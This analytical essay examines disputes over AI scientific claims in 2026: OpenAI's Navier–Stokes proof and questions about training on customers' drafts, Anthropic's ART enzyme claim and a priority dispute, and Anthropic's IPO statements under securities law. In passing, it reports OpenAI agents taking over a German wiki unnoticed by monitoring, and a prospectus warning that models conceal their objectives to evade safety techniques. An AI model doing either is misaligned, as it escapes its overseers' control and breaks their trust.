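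There is no recording of the remark, and TNW noted that nobody had independently tested either account. But Bubeck's own version is enough to justify the criticism. A senior employee of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars brought up an academic's career while they were arguing about publicity. Even if it was only clumsy advice, many people in Buckmaster's position would have heard it as a threat. Bubeck does seem to have meant well at the start, since in his first message he told Alpöge that the pair should have all the academic honours and offered to share the prompts.

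### A customer's unpublished drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked on the calls whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff answered that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI answered in writing on 8 September. It stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Buckmaster had written the night before that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, and that "I am not accusing anyone of anything". After reading OpenAI's answer, however,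 he pointed out that the model had begun training on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had their result, and asked whether it was ethical "to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer".

The model began training at the end of August, so their drafts could have reached it. The date doesn't establish that they did, because a model isn't necessarily trained on conversations from the month its training starts.

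There is decent evidence that nobody at OpenAI read the drafts. Bubeck's team thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and he says he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved Euler. Anyone who had seen the drafts would have known that. Alpöge replied to Bubeck's first message by asking exactly which theorem OpenAI was claiming, which suggests that neither side knew what the other had.

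The rumour was not much of a guide to the method either. Glazer later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would have pointed OpenAI towards A and B rather than C and D. But the economist Kevin Bryan, who defended OpenAI against the charge of training on the drafts, wrote that the company had pursued a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. He did not say how he knew. Buckmaster's own email of 3 September may also have been a clue, because it revealed that a specialist in fluids was involved, though it didn't describe the method. He sent it at about the time OpenAI was deciding to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it made that decision because of its agents' Euler proof, and dated internal messages could confirm this.

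The agents could in principle have found the drafts on their own. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. The agents could read only a stored copy of the internet. This is reassuring, but OpenAI's monitoring had recently failed to notice some of its agents taking over a German wiki. Kahn (2026) mentions the takeover in the newsletter *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* and says OpenAI had stayed quiet about it.

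The possibility that the model was trained on the drafts is harder to rule out. Buckmaster thought it suspicious that a model had chosen the same unusual approach within days. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, the official problem allows an outside force, and 10,000 agents can try many approaches. At a press briefing reported by Scientific American, Bubeck accepted that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to the pair's, while OpenAI maintained that the proofs differ significantly. More worryingly, when Alpöge began reading the proof, it reminded him of another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not released. If a detailed comparison showed that the two shared an unusual step found nowhere in the published literature, that would be real evidence that the drafts had influenced the model. So far this is a first impression of a very long paper, and two teams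 extending the same earlier work could easily arrive at similar steps.

OpenAI's rules would have allowed the training in some circumstances. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on what people enter into its services for individuals, including Codex, unless they opt out. By default, it does not train on data from its business products. Buckmaster paid OpenAI from his research funds, but neither he nor the company has said which plan the pair used or whether they had opted out. Removing their names from the data would not have protected the pair, because a sequence of lemmas is just as useful without its author's name.

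Consent to training also covers less than the rules might suggest. According to the help page, users' content makes the models better at solving "your specific problems". A mathematician who leaves the setting on may reasonably expect the model to get better at helping mathematicians, but she has hardly agreed to help the company solve her own problem before she does. In a similar situation, a referee who reads an unpublished manuscript must not use its ideas. A company that sells research tools and also competes for discoveries sees far more unpublished work than any referee, so it has at least as much reason to accept such a rule. The simplest version would exclude scientists' drafts from training unless their authors opt in.

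OpenAI's statement was at least more candid than Mark Sellke's earlier reply to Andreas Thom. According to Notebookcheck, Thom had asked a similar question about his ChatGPT sessions, and Sellke had answered in a single line. OpenAI admitted what it did not know, and Alpöge gave it "props" for "straight coming clean".

Nothing public shows that the drafts helped, and it would be wrong to call this theft. But Wu (2026) fairly complains in *"We Don't Train on Your Data" Is a Promise* that the person whose work was at stake had no way to check. OpenAI could do more to find out whether the drafts helped. With the pair's permission, it could search its training data for unusual formulas from their drafts, which would work even on data without names. It could also release the agents' logs, as TNW suggested, so that outside mathematicians could see where each main idea first appeared.

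### Why neither side waited

Researchers have long used coordinated publication to settle races fairly. The cold fusion teams had agreed to submit their papers on the same day, but the University of Utah broke the agreement. OpenAI's offer to let Buckmaster and Alpöge publish first was reasonable in principle, and Altman said the company had also offered to suggest that they receive the prize. But OpenAI made the offer on a Sunday, after it had a finished proof, to someone who had not seen that proof and was worried about where it had come from.

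An agreement would have been easier on 3 September. Each side could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but can later prove that the files existed on that date. Galileo used anagrams for the same purpose. The two sides could then have described their work to a mathematician they both trusted and agreed on a date for announcing it. This would not have answered the question about training data, but it would have given Buckmaster less reason to fear that OpenAI was using the conversation to catch up.

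OpenAI also had less reason to hurry than it had thought. At first it believed that a rival had already solved the problem, so in the earlier model of when to announce, the chance q of losing the race looked close to one. By the end of the calls, it knew that the pair had solved only Euler. They might eventually have solved Navier–Stokes too, since Terence Tao saw no obstacle in principle to their method doing so, but a delay of two or three weeks would probably have done OpenAI little harm. Once Buckmaster had described the proof in public, OpenAI had a good reason to publish it, because people were arguing about a proof they could not read. The two sides released their results about half a day apart, in the order OpenAI had first proposed, but without the agreement that would have made the release friendly.

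The race lowered the quality of Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers. Buckmaster had told OpenAI on 3 September that they had decided against rushing out a Lean proof with an unpolished preprint, because he wanted people to read a normal mathematical argument first. Four days later they rushed them out anyway. He wrote that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop", apologised for it and blamed outside pressure. In the protein studies by Hill and Stein, haste lowered the quality of the data. Here Lean guaranteed that the theorem was right, but readers went without an explanation that they might have had within weeks.

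Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had so far learned little from OpenAI's proof. Twenty-five Fields medallists expressed some of the resentment this caused in a declaration on 11 September.

In October OpenAI pledged $5 million, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked to the anger among mathematicians. The pledge is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians to evaluate research that AI has produced, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The money will help with the large amount of reading. By then OpenAI's online collection of mathematics held 719 manuscripts, after three withdrawals. But the money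 does not resolve Buckmaster's complaint about the calls or his question about the drafts.

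## Anthropic's claim of a biological discovery, September 2026

On 23 September, fifteen days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic reported in a blog post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its model had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Within days some biologists objected that this was hardly a discovery, and one said his own team had found the system first.

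The result came from a biology laboratory that few people knew existed. Anthropic had formed the research group in the spring but did not confirm that it ran the laboratory until 18 September, when it told TechCrunch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

### What the agents found

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. Anthropic's staff asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions (rounded to 21 hours and 950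 agents in the blog post). They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

One report concerned jumbo phages, bacterial viruses with unusually large genomes. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an odd enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern consists of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. The gene for the enzyme, which earlier studies had identified, lies nearby, as does a partner gene whose role is unknown. Anthropic named the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

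Human scientists did the laboratory work. In their tests, the array of repeats produced a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up to 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the array has a function for the virus. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, or that it acted on the RNAs.

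*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues released with the blog post, describes the search and the tests. All six authors work for Anthropic, which put the paper on its own website without peer review. The paper gives numbers for each stage of the search, which is more than OpenAI had done for its results in May and August. But Anthropic's own staff did the tests for ART, while an earlier biology result had faced a tougher test. In August, two outside companies made and tested proteins that Claude had designed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, released the protein sequences and the test data with Anthropic.

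The blog post and the paper give different accounts of how much people contributed. According to the post, the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the paper, the search ran without human intervention, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The post therefore describes the search correctly but leaves out some of the human work that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more accurate when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

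### What the comparison with CRISPR implied

CRISPR is an immune system that many bacteria have. Their DNA contains a row of identical repeats, separated by scraps of DNA from past viruses. The cell copies the scraps into RNA. If a matching virus returns, the RNA binds to its genetic material and triggers an enzyme that often cuts it up, as Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains. By supplying their own RNA, scientists can direct the enzyme to cut almost any gene, which is why CRISPR became so valuable in medicine.

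Researchers in Osaka noticed the DNA repeats now called CRISPR in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 others realised that the sequences between the repeats matched viral DNA, and an experiment in 2007 confirmed that they gave bacteria immunity. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a programmable tool in 2012 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2020.

Anthropic opened its post with CRISPR and two other oddities of nature that had become important tools. It then wrote that ART had characteristics that scientists had found together in only a handful of other systems, "all of which are programmable". In the same sentence, it admitted that it did not know what ART does. ART resembles CRISPR in layout, but none of the ART arrays has the genes for cutting enzymes that normally accompany CRISPR.

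The statement about the other systems may be true, but it is weak evidence about ART. Biologists find out that a system is programmable only after studying it closely, and they prefer to study the ones that look promising. A similar-looking system that nobody has studied can't appear on the list. Anthropic also chose which characteristics to compare after it had seen ART. A reader without this background could easily conclude that Claude had probably found the next gene editor. Amodei wrote that ART's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear, and the post would have benefited from the same "if any". The post's comparison is implicit hype in Intemann's sense, though a fairly mild case because the main caveat came so early.

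News outlets varied in how strongly they stated the claim. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), a Reuters story, had a more cautious headline than Anthropic's own. Manney's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026) had a less cautious one.

### Whether a pattern is a discovery

The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

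Work on another bacterial reverse transcriptase shows what it takes to explain how such an enzyme works. In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman used electron microscopy to see how a piece of RNA holds six copies of the enzyme together and serves as the template for the DNA the enzyme makes. They used biochemical tests to identify the parts of the enzyme that probably start each DNA strand. They also found triggers for this process in the virus and silencers in the bacterium. Nobody has published comparable work on ART.

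Still, Harrington's standard is stricter than biologists usually apply to each other. In 2023 a team that included Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a search algorithm to find 188 rare kinds of CRISPR system. The team tested only four, according to Live Science's *188 new types of CRISPR revealed by algorithm*. Two made precise cuts in DNA in human cells, and another was a new type that targets RNA. Few people would deny that the team discovered the other 184. The Osaka researchers also get credit for noticing the CRISPR repeats, although they didn't know what the repeats were for.

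Anthropic could fairly say that Claude had found an unusual pattern. Calling it an "enzyme system" went further, because the term implied that the parts work together, which nobody had shown. Zhang read the paper before the announcement, and Anthropic quoted him as calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating, which is how a scientist describes a good lead.

Yoon and colleagues had stronger evidence for a claim about Claude itself. They point out that ordinary search programs find only the features they are programmed to find, so a person still has to check the results for anything odd. Here an agent noticed something odd while reading the DNA. Biologists had already written programs that search genomes for repeats, so this is less novel than it sounds, but a general-purpose model that can do it unprompted would save them a lot of reading. A headline about that ability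 would have been less exciting but much easier to defend.

### Who noticed the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told *The New York Times* that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when he first came across them in jumbo phages. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he said. The team had not published its findings. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems."

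Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Nothing Mestre said contradicts this. Merton's account of priority also favours Anthropic, because Mestre's team had not yet published its findings. But Anthropic had made a broader claim in the blog post, that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features". If Mestre's dates are right, Claude was not the first to notice the repeats. It might still have been the first to notice the whole combination of features, since the remarks the *Times* quoted do not mention the partner gene. Dated drafts of Mestre's thesis could show how much he knew and when.

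An agent that searches the literature can't find what specialists know but have not published. Anthropic's scientists could have asked specialists, and Mestre was an obvious choice because he had published surveys of bacterial reverse transcriptases. They may have been reluctant to reveal their finding to a possible competitor. Researchers often keep results unpublished for the same reason. But Anthropic's scientists could have avoided the problem without asking anyone, by writing that no published work described the repeats.

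According to TechCrunch, Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had already found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found".

### Mestre's conversations with Claude

Mestre's team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, which gave Claude unpublished information. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story, reports that Mestre believes Claude's finding matched the team's work. He was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models" and has stopped using Claude, though he has presented no evidence that the information was used this way.

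Anthropic's denial was firmer than the one OpenAI had given Buckmaster, because OpenAI had not ruled out training on user-derived data. Anthropic said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders cannot check either statement. In August 2025 Anthropic had announced that it would train on chats from personal accounts unless users opted out, so it would help to know what kind of account Mestre's team used and exactly which models the denial covers.

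There is some evidence that Claude found the pattern independently. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show the agent noticing the repeats in the DNA in front of it. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that it was detecting repetition rather than remembering a conversation. This doesn't exclude the possibility that something in its training made the agent more likely to focus on that enzyme, but the agents were surveying about 200,000 clusters and didn't need a tip to reach it. Shipman's remark also supports Anthropic's account, because if many specialists knew about these systems, the pattern was probably not very hard to spot, though their knowledge would also make the finding less new.

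Independent discovery is therefore the more likely explanation. Anthropic could strengthen the case by letting outside biologists compare the complete transcripts with Mestre's files and look for unusual shared details.

### Why biology is harder to settle

Anthropic's announcement bundled together several statements that need different kinds of evidence.

| Statement about ART | How to check it | Position after the announcement |
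|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | Read the DNA sequence | Not in dispute |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Measure the RNA in cells | Anthropic's tests support it |
| The enzyme is active | Test whether it makes DNA | Not shown |
| The RNAs direct the enzyme | Change the RNAs and see whether its behaviour changes | Not shown |
| The system helps the virus | Disable it and compare infections | Not shown |
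| It could become a useful tool | Make it work in other cells | Not shown |

Only the first statement is as easy to check as a proof in Lean. The others need experiments, and a negative result can be hard to interpret. If the enzyme does nothing in a test tube, it may be inactive, or the scientists may have left out something it needs. Other laboratories then have to repeat the work under different conditions, which can take years.

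Mathematicians also begin with an agreed statement of the problem. Fefferman's official text defined what would count as solving the Navier–Stokes problem, so critics could argue only about whether OpenAI had solved the version that mattered. No one had defined in advance what would count as discovering ART, so Harrington and Anthropic could agree on every measurement in the table and still disagree about whether anyone has made a discovery.

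Some biological claims have a clear test. A company with the right equipment could measure whether the proteins Claude designed in August stuck to their targets, and how tightly. Anthropic could have set a similar test for ART by naming the next experiment and the result that would show that the RNAs direct the enzyme.

Anthropic updated the post on 28 October. The summary line now describes "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown", but the headline and the opening claim are the same. In mid-November Anthropic's science page featured other biology projects and no further work on ART. No independent test of the system is known, and the dispute with Mestre is unresolved.

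### Whether the tool or its user discovers

The article in MIT Technology Review attributed part of the anger to the way AI companies describe their systems. Astronomers don't write that a telescope discovered a planet without their help. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is useful scientific work, and it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it. But the article argued that once a company announces that the chatbot made a discovery, people can only call the result a breakthrough or a failure.

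In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman reject the view that only someone with capacities such as understanding or self-awareness can discover anything, though they assume that AI systems lack these capacities. On their account, a discoverer is whoever successfully crosses a gap in what people know. Claude could then count as a discoverer, but this would not settle the case of ART, because the largest gap is what ART does, which is still unknown.

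The comparison with a telescope understates Claude's role, because Claude judged the DNA pattern to be odd, checked whether anyone had seen it before and wrote a report. But people chose the kind of enzyme and the database, ran the experiments and directed the later analysis. "Anthropic's scientists found an unusual DNA pattern after Claude flagged it" would describe the work well.

Anthropic credits Claude in the headline of its blog post, while its paper lists six people as authors. Naming Claude has commercial value because Anthropic sells access to it.

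RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had predicted that such arguments would last a long time, partly because it is hard to tell whether a language model is showing intelligence or drawing on existing knowledge. Mestre's suspicion is a particularly awkward example because the knowledge would be his own. Harrington suggested that companies should set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

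### Did the share offering affect the wording?

Anthropic was already preparing its share offering when it announced ART, and it priced the offering exactly eight weeks later. No public document or witness directly supports the inference that the offering made the company describe ART more boldly.

Anthropic had other reasons to want attention for ART. It sells Claude Science, a research workbench, to drug companies. It also announced its own drug discovery programme, partly to win credibility with those customers, according to R&D World. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the two executives who announced that programme, is an author of the ART paper. That is a more specific conflict of interest than the share offering. If the aim was to impress drug companies, the wording partly backfired, since the head of one of the largest endorsed Harrington's criticism.

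OpenAI had just announced its Navier–Stokes proof, so rivalry may have encouraged a bold headline too. The timing may also reflect public interest in the laboratory after TechCrunch revealed it, since Anthropic had a result to show. The company was already publicising its work in biology. On 17 September, the day before the laboratory became public, it had published *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), about making biologists' software faster.

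The laboratory's next announcement, *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026), is a rough test because it came out on 4 November, two weeks before Anthropic set its share price. Vaults are large hollow particles in the cells of humans and many other organisms, and their function is unknown. The team had worked out the structure of a vault built from a phage protein. The title was modest, and the post described how Claude had helped at each step, with a link to the paper at the top. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026), reports that the team tested 44 candidate proteins, found that seven formed vault-like particles, and confirmed the structures of four.

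The November post was more careful than the September one, even though investors were about to decide what to pay for Anthropic's shares. This makes the share offering a less convincing explanation for the September post's language than the wish to sell Claude to scientists and keep up with OpenAI. The comparison doesn't entirely rule out the offering's influence, because Anthropic may have learned from the criticism in September, or its lawyers may have become stricter as the sale approached.

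## Promises about science in Anthropic's share offering

On 10 November 2026, six days after its restrained post about vault particles, Anthropic began its roadshow with a video that made a much bolder claim about medicine. In it, Dario Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the prediction and some of the scorn that followed. Medical experts objected that long clinical trials rule out complete cures so soon, and the biotechnology executive Rami Elghandour said that such a claim in a pitch to investors reeked "of desperation".

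Amodei's only qualification in the sentence about cancer was "I think". His other qualifications concerned AI's future in general. He said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and that society would trust the company that "gets the risks right". He also said Anthropic had to manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

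Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that describes the company to buyers, is worded more carefully than Amodei's remarks in the video. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". That passage lists cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease but not mental illness, and it gives no date. In the video, Amodei left out "potentially" and gave a deadline.

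Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it had begun making biological discoveries with Claude, including "a molecular machine" that might become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". This is almost certainly ART, the viral system the company had announced in September. Whatever the reasons for the September post, Anthropic later used the disputed discovery to sell shares. It did not change the post's summary to say that the system's function was unknown until two days after filing the prospectus.

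Amodei probably believes what he told investors. He had already made the forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's. He also answered the objection about trials, arguing that they are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so a drug that worked very well could pass much faster. In the same essay he cautioned that "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," a line that *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalled after the listing. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that on the day trading began, he spoke about a treatment that had come too late for his father.

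Amodei already believed that AI could cure diseases, but in 2026 he became willing to use this as a selling point. Earlier that year he rejected a director's suggestion that Anthropic publicise AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery, Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. In August he wrote that talk of AI curing cancer was more of a cliché than an inspiration and that most people found it deceptive, according to 박's *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (2026). Three months later he made that promise himself. The share offering is a good explanation for the timing of his promise, but a poor one for his belief in it.

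### The offering, stage by stage

US law divides a share offering into stages and limits what a company may say in each, so that buyers rely on the prospectus rather than publicity.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What the law allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Ordinary business news and a bare notice, but no public offer |
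| 26 October | Filed the prospectus publicly | Offers, but no sales |
| 10 November | Began the roadshow, proposing 825 million shares at $70 to $78 | Offers, but no sales |
| 18 November | Set the price at $83 for 980 million shares, after the SEC let the registration take effect | Sales |
| 19 November | Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange | Sales |

Before the public filing, the ban on offers covers any publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Rule 135 makes an exception for a short notice. In the notice it published on 1 June, Anthropic announced the draft, said that it had not set a price or a number of shares, and stated that the notice was not an offer, but said nothing about Claude.

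Companies may also keep publishing the kind of factual news they regularly give customers, so the ART post in September was probably lawful. That exception doesn't cover forecasts by a company that is not yet listed. If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers have a year to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's offering. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for its accuracy.

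Anthropic waited the required minimum of 15 days between its public filing and its roadshow. During the roadshow, executives may be as enthusiastic as they like, provided they don't contradict the prospectus. SEC staff ask for missing information but don't vouch for the truth of what the company writes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

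Anthropic's price range at the start of the roadshow implied an offering of $58 billion to $64 billion. The final terms came to $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this with the previous record, SpaceX's $75 billion in June. The banks' option to buy 147 million more shares brings the total to $93.5 billion. Demand was evidently strong, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the forecast about disease.

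Anthropic needed the money because it had committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50 (Bercea, *Anthropic IPO*), about a third more than the $83 that buyers in the offering paid.

### When a false or hopeful statement breaks the law

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its prospectus misstates a material fact or leaves out one that readers need to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. A similar rule covers the roadshow, but there a company can defend itself by showing that it could not have discovered the mistake with reasonable care. Investors who sue over statements made outside an offering must usually prove intent or recklessness.

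A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Suppose ART has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tool worth $10 billion. That chance is worth about $100 million, which is half the value of a $200 million biotechnology company but less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. A statement about the enzyme could therefore be material in the biotechnology company's prospectus but not in Anthropic's.

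Courts call vague praise "puffery" and hold that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2009 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against JPMorgan Chase partly because the bank's boasts about integrity and disciplined risk management were too general to mislead anyone. Courts would almost certainly treat "an age of miracles" the same way. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to keep their boasts vague, even though vagueness makes a scientific claim harder to check and so less useful.

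Investors can also sue over an opinion in a prospectus. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that they can do so if the speaker did not hold the opinion, or if the company left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Lower courts have applied this rule leniently to science. The drug company Sanofi expressed confidence that regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis treatment, but did not tell investors that those regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of the treatment's trials. An appeals court dismissed the investors' case in 2016. It reasoned that sophisticated investors know companies and regulators argue about trial design.

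Congress gave forecasts further protection in 1995. A listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if it identifies the statement as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded first share offerings from this protection, so Amodei's forecast of 10 November lacked it, though the same forecast made on a call with shareholders next year would normally have it. Anthropic can still invoke an older doctrine, developed by judges, which applies to first offerings and under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. The warnings have to address the thing forecast, so a warning about cyberattacks would not help with a forecast about Alzheimer's.

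### Fines for "AI washing"

Regulators have already punished companies for "AI washing", their term for false claims about a product's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers agreed to pay the SEC penalties, Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Delphia had falsely said that it fed its clients' data into a system for picking investments. In October 2024 Rimar Capital and two of its executives agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties over an AI trading system that did not exist as they had described it.

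In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which had been listed on an exchange, had exaggerated how well its software took drive-through orders. People had to help with most of them. The SEC imposed no fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They allege that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases he attributed to AI. Consumer law also applies to claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $193,000 after the agency found that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

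An investigator can check all of these claims against the company's records because they concerned what a product already did, but no such records exist for a forecast about curing cancer. The fines are also tiny for a large company. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which averages out to more than the total of Rimar's penalties every three minutes.

Lawsuits by investors are a bigger threat. In January 2025 a federal court in New York let investors continue a lawsuit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, over statements in its 2022 share offering that it used AI in its logistics. The court dismissed their fraud claims because they had not adequately alleged intent, but their claims about the offering documents did not require intent. If Anthropic had to pay $10 a share to everyone who bought in its offering, the total would be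 about $11 billion.

### A theorem, a discovery and a cure

OpenAI could write in a future prospectus that its model proved that a smooth force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit. The statement would be true, so under these rules investors could complain only about what the company left out. They might reasonably want to know that the proof cost millions of dollars, since they are judging whether the company can do such work profitably. They would have no reason to care that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method, so OpenAI could legally leave them out, even though this would be the worst omission by scientific custom.

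Anthropic's sentence about a "molecular machine" is more open to legal challenge. A court would probably not call it false, because biologists do use the phrase for enzymes and Anthropic qualifies its claim about the tool's usefulness with "might" and "perhaps". But investors could say they needed to know that nobody had shown the enzyme to be active, and that another biologist said he had noticed the repeats first. Anthropic would answer that one enzyme is immaterial to a company of its size. The investors' better argument is that they took the discovery as evidence that Claude can do research, which matters a great deal to the company's value. A journal referee would ask for the missing experiment or a weaker sentence without needing to consider the company's value.

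Amodei's forecast of cures is the boldest of these statements, but it would still be hard to sue over. "I think" marks it as an opinion, and the 2024 essay is good evidence that he holds it. Investors would have to show that he left out something important about its basis. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trials to approval, and that about 8 per cent of those entering trials succeeded. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day of the roadshow would win approval in the spring of 2037, after Amodei's deadline. Amodei could reply that the average reflects drugs found without powerful AI, and that Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. A court would probably also treat the slowness of drug development as common knowledge.

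Scientists may make forecasts too, but they usually have to give their reasons where others can criticize them. Amodei had done so in his essay, but in the roadshow he gave a date to people who may never have read it. By Intemann's definition this is hype, and more serious than the September post about ART, because the exaggeration was larger and the audience was deciding whether to buy shares. Many of them were not professional investors. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had considered reserving up to 20 per cent of the shares for individuals, whose money an analyst called "less sensitive to price". On the other hand, Amodei's claim was so sweeping that even an amateur could see it was a hope, whereas few people can judge whether an enzyme system is new.

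### Do warnings of danger sell shares?

Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a prospectus of roughly 300. The company warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

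Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks AI executives' doomsday warnings are self-serving. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) reported on 14 September his argument that the warnings could help the companies' competitive position and their share offerings. Fear can lead to regulation that large companies can afford but small ones can't. Warnings also advertise the technology's capability, which investors pay for.

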